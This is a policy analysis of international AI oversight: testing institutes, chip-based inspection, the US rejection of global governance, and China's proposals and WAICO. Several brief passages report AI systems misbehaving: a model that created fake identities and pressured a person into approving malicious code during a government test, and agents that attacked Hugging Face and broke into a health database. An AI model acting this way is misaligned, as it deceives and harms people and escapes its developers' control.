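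None of these bodies is independent of politicians. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary ordered the hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. When CAISI ran extra tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public learned that the administration had accepted a general release, but not how much the results had influenced that decision. In the EU, the Commission both tests models and fines their developers. This gives its testers power, but it also means that a company under investigation has to show its model to the body that may punish it.

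Scholefield and colleagues report that Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. South Korea and India also have them. Schwab and colleagues found no such body outside the EU that could act on its results.

Even a well-equipped institute cannot declare a model safe. The British institute has stated that its evaluations cannot serve as certification, because testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm or be sure they have found everything it can do. The results are also hard to turn into decisions. A model that can't answer advanced questions about biology is unlikely to help someone make a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, therefore proposes tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether people without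 expertise could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

Tests can also cause trouble. During a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious code for a software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic disclosed the incident, according to Bot Mutiny, and the institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

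### The network of institutes, and China

The institutes cooperate through a network that governments formed in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its members as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

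The closest cooperation has been between two members, the British and American institutes. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and in July 2026 they examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. Such cooperation matters most to states that can't do the work themselves. An institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. Some researchers suggest adding regional institutes for states that lack the money or expertise for their own.

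China was not on Belfield's list. Its leadership had promised to establish an institute, but in early 2025 the country still had no official national one. Five organisations, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the standards committee TC260, shared the work. CAICT launched an evaluation initiative in July 2026. Chinese results would not transfer easily to the network in any case, because the two sides test for different things even when they share a concern, such as hazardous chemicals.

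### What international inspection would require

An inspector for a treaty on frontier AI would have to confirm that the models a state declares meet agreed standards and that nobody is training an undeclared one. Researchers have mostly worked on detecting undeclared training. Training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips, which few companies make, so an inspector can start by looking for the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item on the export control list for nuclear technology has at least six.

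Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the methods proposed since 2023 and ranked four groups of them by feasibility. The table lists the most feasible first.

| Method | What an inspector would do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial intelligence | Trace sales and shipments of chips | Who owns large numbers of chips |
| Remote sensing | Look for data centres with satellites and infrared imaging, and monitor energy use | Where the chips are |
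| Inspections | Visit data centres and developers, routinely or on suspicion | Whether a state's declarations are accurate |
| Checks built into chips | Give each chip an identifier, or detect unauthorised clusters of chips | Where a chip is and, in some designs, how its owner uses it |

The two easiest methods locate computing power without showing what anyone does with it. Cloud providers could supply some of this information by reporting how much computation each customer uses. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. But chip-based checks need more research and might require owners to modify or replace existing chips.

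Most proposals would regulate models above a compute threshold and revise that threshold regularly. Many also call for audits of a developer's security and management as well as its models, as regulators do with nuclear power plants.

Proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all below the American and Korean figure of 10^26. The lowest would cover GPT-2, a 2019 model that nobody would now consider dangerous. Some proposals would also let only an international laboratory train the most powerful models, or ban them altogether. Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Some expect governments to show that a model is dangerous, while others want developers to show that it is safe, which no one yet knows how to do fully.

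The researchers also disagree about the legal form. Some want a treaty and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others consider this unrealistic for now because of the rivalry between the United States and China, and would strengthen existing forums and voluntary standards instead.

Belfield suggests a gradual route to an agency. The network's institutes would first test frontier models, then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, monitor whether states follow them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The agency would check each state's system of regulation, and a separate agreement would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The plan assumes that frontier training will still need huge concentrations of chips. If developers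 could spread a training run across many small sites, inspectors would find it much harder to detect.

### Why states that accept testing resist foreign inspectors

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for states to refuse foreign inspectors. Anthropic would not let an American non-profit publish details that might help competitors, and an inspector from a rival state could pass the same details to its government. The theft of model weights would be a greater loss. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Governments also have their own secrets to protect. The tests the United States uses to decide which models count as frontier are classified, so a foreign inspector could not check whether it had applied them correctly.

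Inspectors could do much of their work without seeing a model. Chip records, energy data and the puzzles sent to chips reveal little about how a model works, and auditing a developer's management requires less sensitive information than testing its model's weights. States could leave the most intrusive tests to the developer's home institute and accept its results. This would protect the developer's secrets, but China would have to trust CAISI and the United States would have to trust a Chinese state body, even though inspection is meant to remove the need for such trust.

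Open-weight models are an exception because foreign testers can examine them without entering the developer's offices. British and American testers could examine Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 this way, and Chinese testers can do the same with any open-weight American model. Inspectors would be most useful for closed models and for models not yet released, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

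The argument from sovereignty is that an inspector who could halt a training run would have power over an industry that governments consider vital to their economies and armed forces. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally like their treaty to cover military models, which states have largely excluded even from their domestic laws. A treaty limited to civilian models would be easier to sign but harder to verify, because the same chips can train both kinds.

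Defenders of inspection answer that states have accepted similar limits before. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to inspections on suspicion of a violation, and the IAEA sends teams to nuclear plants to read documents, interview staff and assess attitudes to safety. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, a network of institutes would decide whether a model posed an unacceptable risk, but the state where the developer works would have to enforce the decision. This protects sovereignty, though a state that wanted the model badly enough could ignore the finding.

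States might accept intrusive inspections in exchange for something they want. Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement. Belfield's proposal to offer advanced chips uses the same reasoning. The chips would appeal most to countries that import them. The United States already controls exports of the most advanced chips, so it would need another reason to admit inspectors.

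## Why does the United States reject global governance of AI?

Trump administration officials reject global governance of AI, including foreign inspectors. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). Five months later, at a summit in New Delhi, he said: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He went on to say he objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control". That objection may not cover a shared technical standard, which gives nobody centralized control, although rejecting all global governance would, taken literally, rule one out.

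Kratsios returned to the Security Council in September 2026 and warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. His wording implies that he accepts dialogue itself.

President Trump spoke more loosely to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called the technology "super intelligence" and described it as "almost completely good", with "bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist regulation". If he said "robust", he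 was also rejecting strict rules at home, although Kratsios had said in New Delhi that some regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust. "Globalist" fits the administration's other statements better. In both versions, Trump named no specific rule he wanted to block.

### The reasons officials give

The main reason is sovereignty. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He thought international efforts were either symbolic or took away a country's self-determination. The argument has some force because voters can replace a government that passes a bad AI law but can't vote out an international regulator, and many states must agree to change a treaty. Countries also want different things from AI rules, as the weak overlap between American and Chinese documents on privacy suggests.

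Officials also believe that international bodies would slow the technology down. Kratsios complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He did not want AI to be treated like nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that countries had abandoned for decades. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Supporters of an international agency also cite nuclear power, but as an example of successful inspection. The rules that held back nuclear power were mostly national, so Kratsios's comparison is a stronger argument against heavy regulation in general than against international bodies.

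Another objection is that rivals could use international institutions for their own ends. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, spoke in June 2026 of the "myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the "so-called" World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China is setting up. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that American diplomats said in 2025 that they would use international forums to promote approaches that reflect American values and counter authoritarian ones.

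The US rejection of global governance is closely related to a fear of censorship. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes governments more likely to use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In the same speech, he dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations. In New Delhi, he promised partners American models "without embedded political orthodoxies".

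The fear of censorship has a factual basis. China's national testing standard protects "core socialist values", so if the United States negotiated a definition of a safe model with China, that definition could cover political speech. But neither the UN's scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue has the power to impose such a definition.

Finally, officials think the leading country should set the standard by selling the best products. "The gold standard in AI is made in America", Kratsios said. He said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms live outside the United States. Landau credited private enterprise: "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did."

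The United States would rather not negotiate because American technical choices spread with American products anyway. This approach gives other countries no reason to agree unless they get something in return. It also depends on a lead over China that CAISI put at only about eight months in April 2026.

### Exports in place of rules

The main thing Washington offers is American technology. The American AI Exports Program sells partner countries what officials call the "American AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. In February 2026 the administration added several kinds of support, which the White House described in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026):

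- The Commerce Department will build partner countries' leading AI companies into the packages it exports to them.
- The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank to help countries pay for AI, and the Export-Import Bank and other agencies have new financing programmes.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will send people with technical skills to help governments use AI in public services.
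- The standards institute NIST will help industry develop standards for secure AI agents that work with one another.

Officials present these exports as a route to sovereignty. Kratsios told the summit that no country can realistically build every part of the stack itself, and that a country that waits until it has tried would fall behind. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, prefers the phrase "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. In both accounts, a country can be sovereign while depending on American suppliers.

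The second part of the offer is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other materials for AI. Its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after ten joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. Helberg called the coalition "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (Prokerala, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). Its first practical project is Pax Pass, a scheme to verify valuable cargo such as chips and speed it through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The State Department expects to fund three related projects for $1 million to $50 million each.

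In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). China's official *Science and Technology Daily* dismissed it in the headline *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

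The third part is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the United States and 34 other countries signed around the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The one-page text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, prioritises pro-innovation regulation, cooperation on supply chains, and private investment. The signatories want companies to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems, and they may export AI technology together.

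### Almost nothing on oversight

The AI Opportunity statement does not mention dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, incident reporting or outside checks. It mentions testing only once, in reference to companies' freedom to test their products. It uses the word "trusted" several times without defining it or requiring any signatory to show that a model deserves the label. Governments only "aim", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend" to act, so the statement does not commit them to doing anything.

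Pax Silica's checks apply to shipments. Pax Pass can help show where a chip came from and where it is going, which would also help anyone trying to find undeclared training runs, but it cannot show what a model can do. The closest the American offer comes to oversight of models is NIST's work on voluntary standards for AI agents.

The signatories do not necessarily all share the American view. The AI Opportunity statement does not mention global governance or the UN, so a government could sign it and still want a treaty. The EU joined Pax Silica while enforcing the world's most demanding law on frontier models. Panama's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework, and called for independent audits of AI systems, according to a UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*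 (2025). Nine months later, Panama joined Pax Silica and agreed to host its first project.

### How the American position changed

Under President Biden, the United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later recalled that 120 states had co-sponsored it and all 193 members, which include China and Russia, had joined the consensus. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. States agreed that developers should design, test and deploy AI systems in line with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that nobody should use AI to undermine peace or repress human rights.

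That December the United States used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the council's second formal meeting on AI (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned that hackers could use AI to make attacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments were using it to watch journalists (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). The British ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

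The US position changed within weeks of Trump's return to office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios later put it, and the country declined to sign the declaration. A year later, the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

Trump's policy differs from Biden's less in substance than in tone. The 2024 resolution was not binding and created no regulator, so the United States did not submit to "centralized control" under Biden either. Although the Biden administration cooperated at the UN, its "diffusion framework" limited exports of advanced AI chips and put partners such as India in a second tier. Trump repealed the framework, so many governments now have easier access to American hardware but less American support at the UN.

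### What the refusal leaves open

The administration rejects global governance of AI but has itself proposed a narrow agreement. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the UN could play a "constructive" role. The following month an American diplomat told a UN committee that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements" (US government, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). Both proposals would use AI to check limits on weapons, without placing limits on AI itself.

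American officials also do some international work on the risks of frontier models. CAISI tests models with its British counterpart. G7 leaders, including Trump, agreed in June 2026 to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The administration made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that September. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the account describes no safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

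The United States still takes some part in the UN's discussions. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. She was a fairly junior representative for the first AI forum to include all 193 member states. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in 2025 that people had misread American scepticism and that the United States could still lead within an inclusive process.

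In practice, the administration seems willing to accept voluntary technical standards, joint testing with allies and limited deals with rivals, but it refuses to give an international body authority over American developers. It would accept a shared method for measuring cyber capabilities, but not inspectors who could enter a company's offices or an institution that could pause a training run. It could accept incident reporting if each government chose whether to share the information, but not if an international body could demand it.

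### The objection that risks cross borders

Critics reply that national rules can't contain the danger. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that the risk from AI acting outside human control was one that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Australia, for example, had no authority over how OpenAI built or tested the agent that got into the country's health database. The American argument from sovereignty therefore also supports the critics, because a US decision not to regulate developers can put people at risk who have no vote in American elections.

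The heads of two American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, sided with the critics at that meeting. They said that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and urged governments to set global standards (Swartz, 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*). Their position is awkward for an administration that credits companies with America's lead, but it does not refute Kratsios, who could answer that large companies benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

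In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) described the Trump administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules. She contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese President Xi Jinping's more cautious position.

The administration has mostly answered concerns about cross-border harm by questioning the risks, as Kratsios did in 2025, or by promising careful management, as Trump did in Shenzhen. It could make a better case by arguing that preventing such harm does not require a global regulator. The United States could control its own developers properly and arrange to warn affected countries when something goes wrong. But that would take stronger domestic oversight than the current voluntary system, and this approach would not address a dangerous model from a country that declined to cooperate.

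### Whether partners can rely on American models

A second criticism concerns the offer itself. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 covered citizens of allied countries as well as rival ones, and the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, by Rasser's count. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, wrote on 1 July that the episode "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The timing was particularly bad because Washington presented the AI Opportunity statement on 25 June, while the controls were still in force.

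In New Delhi, Kratsios had promised partners infrastructure that American companies would build for them: "They build it; it's yours." That promise covers data centres and chips, but it is much harder to make for a closed model, which stays on the developer's servers and under American law. In June, a country that had bought an American data centre would still have owned it, but its citizens could not have used Anthropic's best models from it.

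The administration defended the controls as a response to a specific security threat. While they were in force, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Such a scheme would reassure the countries it included but also confirm that Washington decides who gets access. The signatories of the AI Opportunity statement hope to "expand access to AI compute" and advance innovation in trusted models, but nothing in the text would stop the United States from cutting off a model again.

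Kratsios also offered American open-source models, which partners can run and adapt themselves. No government can switch these models off from abroad, so they address the worry about access better than any diplomatic promise. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI offer models with the same advantage. However, nobody can recall open-source models if they prove dangerous.

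## What does China want from international AI governance?

Chinese officials want a worldwide system for governing AI with the United Nations at its centre, an idea Kratsios rejects. But they care about national sovereignty as much as the Americans do, and their proposals leave each government free to decide how it supervises its own developers.

China first set out this position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), a short list of non-binding proposals. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China added a longer plan, the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as a potential "international public good". Its safety provisions call for a system of risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. Chinese diplomats have since repeated the main points of the 2023 initiative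 with few changes.

### The demands that recur

China has consistently asked for the UN to have a central role. In 2023 it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on a new international institution to govern AI. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he repeated this two months later. The UN suits China because China can veto Security Council decisions and developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly.

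China also wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". The reference to social systems means a one-party state would have the same standing as a democracy. Fu told the council in September that AI belongs to all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

Chinese officials use sovereignty to make two arguments. The first is about what AI products do in other countries. The 2023 initiative asks those who supply AI abroad to obey local law, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". That wording is broad enough for a government to object to a foreign chatbot that honestly answers questions about that government's leaders.

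The other argument is aimed at American export controls. The 2023 initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In September 2026, Fu said that countries have the right to choose their own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" force them to take sides. Fu warned that such groups could split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, which would endanger global security. The concern is reasonable, because governments with incompatible systems would find it harder to respond to an incident together. But China's objection to export controls would also rule out one of the few proposed ways to enforce an AI treaty, which is Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to states without a certified system of regulation.

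Under the 2023 initiative, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September 2026, Fu applied this idea to military AI, saying that humans should always make the final decision. For AI in general, he proposed better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks from both the technology itself and its use. This proposal was the part of his statement closest to oversight, and would presumably cover an agent that escapes from its developer. Xinhua's summary does not specify who would warn whom, or how quickly.

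Developing countries' access to AI takes up a growing share of Chinese diplomacy. In September 2025, China proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which describes AI as "inherently empowering" and links it to the UN's development goals. China also works through a Group of Friends at the UN, governments that cooperate on capacity-building. In May 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the group that governance must keep pace with the technology (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

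President Xi Jinping usually speaks about AI in connection with growth. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the digital economy and AI were "engines of innovation-driven growth". He called for an "open ecosystem for innovation" and the broad use of AI, and the passage does not mention testing or dangerous capabilities. A day earlier, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) asked business leaders to deepen cooperation on AI. The emphasis on growth is unsurprising at economic meetings, and Xi did raise safety with President Trump in Shenzhen.

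### What China asks of each overseer

The 2023 initiative asks something of developers, governments and international bodies, but it leaves out most of what would make oversight work.

| Overseer | What China proposed in 2023 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace | Which capabilities to test for, what to publish, and when to stop |
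| Governments | Assess AI by level of risk, regulate it in tiers, protect personal data, set up ethics reviews and keep AI away from terrorists | Whether to examine models before release, when to report an incident, and how to punish a breach |
| Outside bodies | Discuss an international institution within the UN framework | Whether the institution could test models, demand documents or send inspectors; whether private evaluators have a role |

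China asks much less of other countries than of companies at home. A company cannot release a chatbot to the Chinese public until officials accept its filing, but China's international proposals contain no similar requirement. This is consistent with China's view of sovereignty, since an international review before release would let foreigners judge Chinese models.

The initiative also calls for gradual progress, decisions by consensus, and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If every decision needed consensus, no country, including China, would have to accept a rule it disliked. China and the United States are therefore closer than they appear from their speeches. The Center on International Cooperation described them as taking opposite positions in the Security Council in September, and they do disagree about whether a global institution should exist.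 But China's initiative does not offer that institution any power over Chinese developers, and Washington objects most to giving it power over American developers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved beyond proposals to founding its own organisation. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang suggested it at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. In November 2025, Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea. Tanner and colleagues point out that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials were stepping up preparations by June 2026.

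On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon (Caixin Global, 2026), as well as Belarus, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Daily News reported that Xi, at the opening of that year's Shanghai conference, called the new body "an important milestone in the history of AI development".

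Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, and China's legislature had decided to ratify the agreement. A spokesman said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026)). He also promised further efforts to get the organisation running, which suggests it was not yet doing much. A few days earlier the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited more countries along the Mekong river to join (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026)).

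The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), it follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, gives a more practical description in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists three main functions:

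- harmonising technical standards
- making AI systems from different suppliers work together
- supporting open-source AI

### Can WAICO oversee developers?

These descriptions include no oversight powers for WAICO, such as testing models, receiving incident reports, inspecting data centres or delaying releases. They also omit which of its organs would take decisions and how members would vote. The agreement could contain more than the official accounts reveal, but China would have had good reason to announce a power to inspect developers, since it would be the agreement's most striking provision. The ministry's spokesman said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South.

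WAICO's work on standards could still affect oversight. If its members adopted a common method for testing chatbots and each government then required it at home, WAICO would shape what regulators check without having authority over any company. A standard based on China's national one could spread content controls without testing whether a model is good at cyberattacks. A standard that also tested for such capabilities would help members that have no testing institute.

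The closest thing to an outside check in China's offer is a separate, voluntary initiative. The state-linked think tank CAICT launched it at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, asking organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Shanghai conference that month also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethical governance (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026)). The first covers eight areas, including security governance.

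### Open-weight models as part of the offer

China's most useful offer to other countries may be its AI models. In its 2023 initiative, China called for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", and Fu encouraged open source again in September 2026. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of leading models, so a foreign government can run them in its own data centre, keep its citizens' data at home and train them further in local languages. After the Fable 5 episode, it would also value a model that foreign officials cannot switch off.

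The same independence makes these models very hard to supervise after release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers handles every request, and it can look for misuse, close an account, repair a weak safeguard or shut the model down. Anthropic did several of these things with Fable 5 in June 2026.

None of this works once the weights are public. The developer can't see what people ask their own copies, so it doesn't learn of misuse unless somebody reports it. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Users can also weaken or remove the model's safeguards by training it on examples of the answers it refuses to give, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model. A regulator might order the developer to withdraw the model, but the order would not reach copies in other countries.

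Tests of the published model also lose some of their value, because users may have since retrained it or connected it to new tools. The best time for oversight is therefore before publication, as when British and American testers examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the days before its planned release. Afterwards, authorities can still regulate the companies that host a model and, if they can find the people who misuse it, prosecute them.

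China's 2023 initiative calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and also for AI to be available under open-source terms. These goals are in tension. Outsiders can review an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, but nobody can monitor all its copies or trace who is using them.

China gives up little control at home by supporting open weights. Its filing rules apply to whoever offers a service to the public, so officials can still block a Chinese chatbot built on a published model. A country without such rules, or without the staff to enforce them, gets the model and has to manage the risks alone. If the developer trained the model to pass Chinese content tests, it may also carry some of China's restrictions on political content, though new users can try to remove them with further training.

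Supporters of open weights can answer that the models published so far add little danger, because closed models reached the same abilities earlier and defenders have had time to prepare. Kimi K3's limited cyber skills support this view. But if DeepSeek's lag of about eight months also applied to cyber skills, a Chinese developer could match Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, around the end of the year and then publish the weights. Kimi K3's results suggest that this may take longer, but restrictions on closed models would still delay public access to such skills only for a limited time.

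### Universal rules or Chinese influence?

On a generous reading, China sincerely wants rules that apply to everyone. Its demands have barely changed since 2023, when it had no organisation of its own to promote. It voted for the UN's scientific panel, and in September 2025 its vice foreign minister told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)). China also has a practical reason to want such rules, because a country facing American export controls gains from a rule against using technology as a weapon, just as a small country does.

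A more suspicious reading is that China wants to write the rules. In 2023 it asked for an institution within the UN framework, but Caixin Global notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, and sees it as part of an ambition to lead global standards and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues likewise describe an attempt to build an alternative institutional structure. WAICO is not answerable to the General Assembly, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. China started and hosts the organisation, and is by far the strongest AI power among the members named so far. Common standards would probably make it easier for Chinese companies to sell to the other members.

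China also applies its principles selectively. In September, Fu said that countries should choose AI technology according to their needs and the laws of the market. A journalist at the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 9 November cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, despite demand from Chinese technology companies. The spokesman referred the question to other authorities. If the report is right, the Chinese state was overruling its own companies' choice of technology. A sovereign government can do this, but doing so would weaken China's complaint about other governments that restrict the chip trade for their own reasons.

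China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO and open source as one path for global AI, and American export controls as the other. Not every government has chosen between them. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A country that joins both seems to want American chips and Chinese open models without accepting either side's account of how the world should govern AI.

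Both readings are partly right, since a government can believe in universal rules and still want to draft them itself. But the suspicious reading explains WAICO better. If China had mainly wanted a universal institution, it could have focused on the UN's new panel and dialogue, which already include the countries that stayed out of WAICO. China can reply that the UN moves slowly and that the United States opposes any strong body there. The best evidence for that reply would be WAICO adopting a standard inconvenient for Chinese companies, such as compulsory tests before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model.

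### Do Chinese officials and laboratories see catastrophic risk differently?

Official statements may not reflect what Chinese developers think, and some evidence suggests that officials and developers weigh catastrophic risk differently. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges catastrophic risk alongside many other concerns. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security", and in Chinese policy security includes political stability.

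Chinese laboratories differ in how specifically they address extreme dangers. The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write red lines that are more precise than anything in China's international proposals. The commercial developers' joint pledges contain no such limits, so many of these companies are less explicit about extreme dangers than Chinese officials are.

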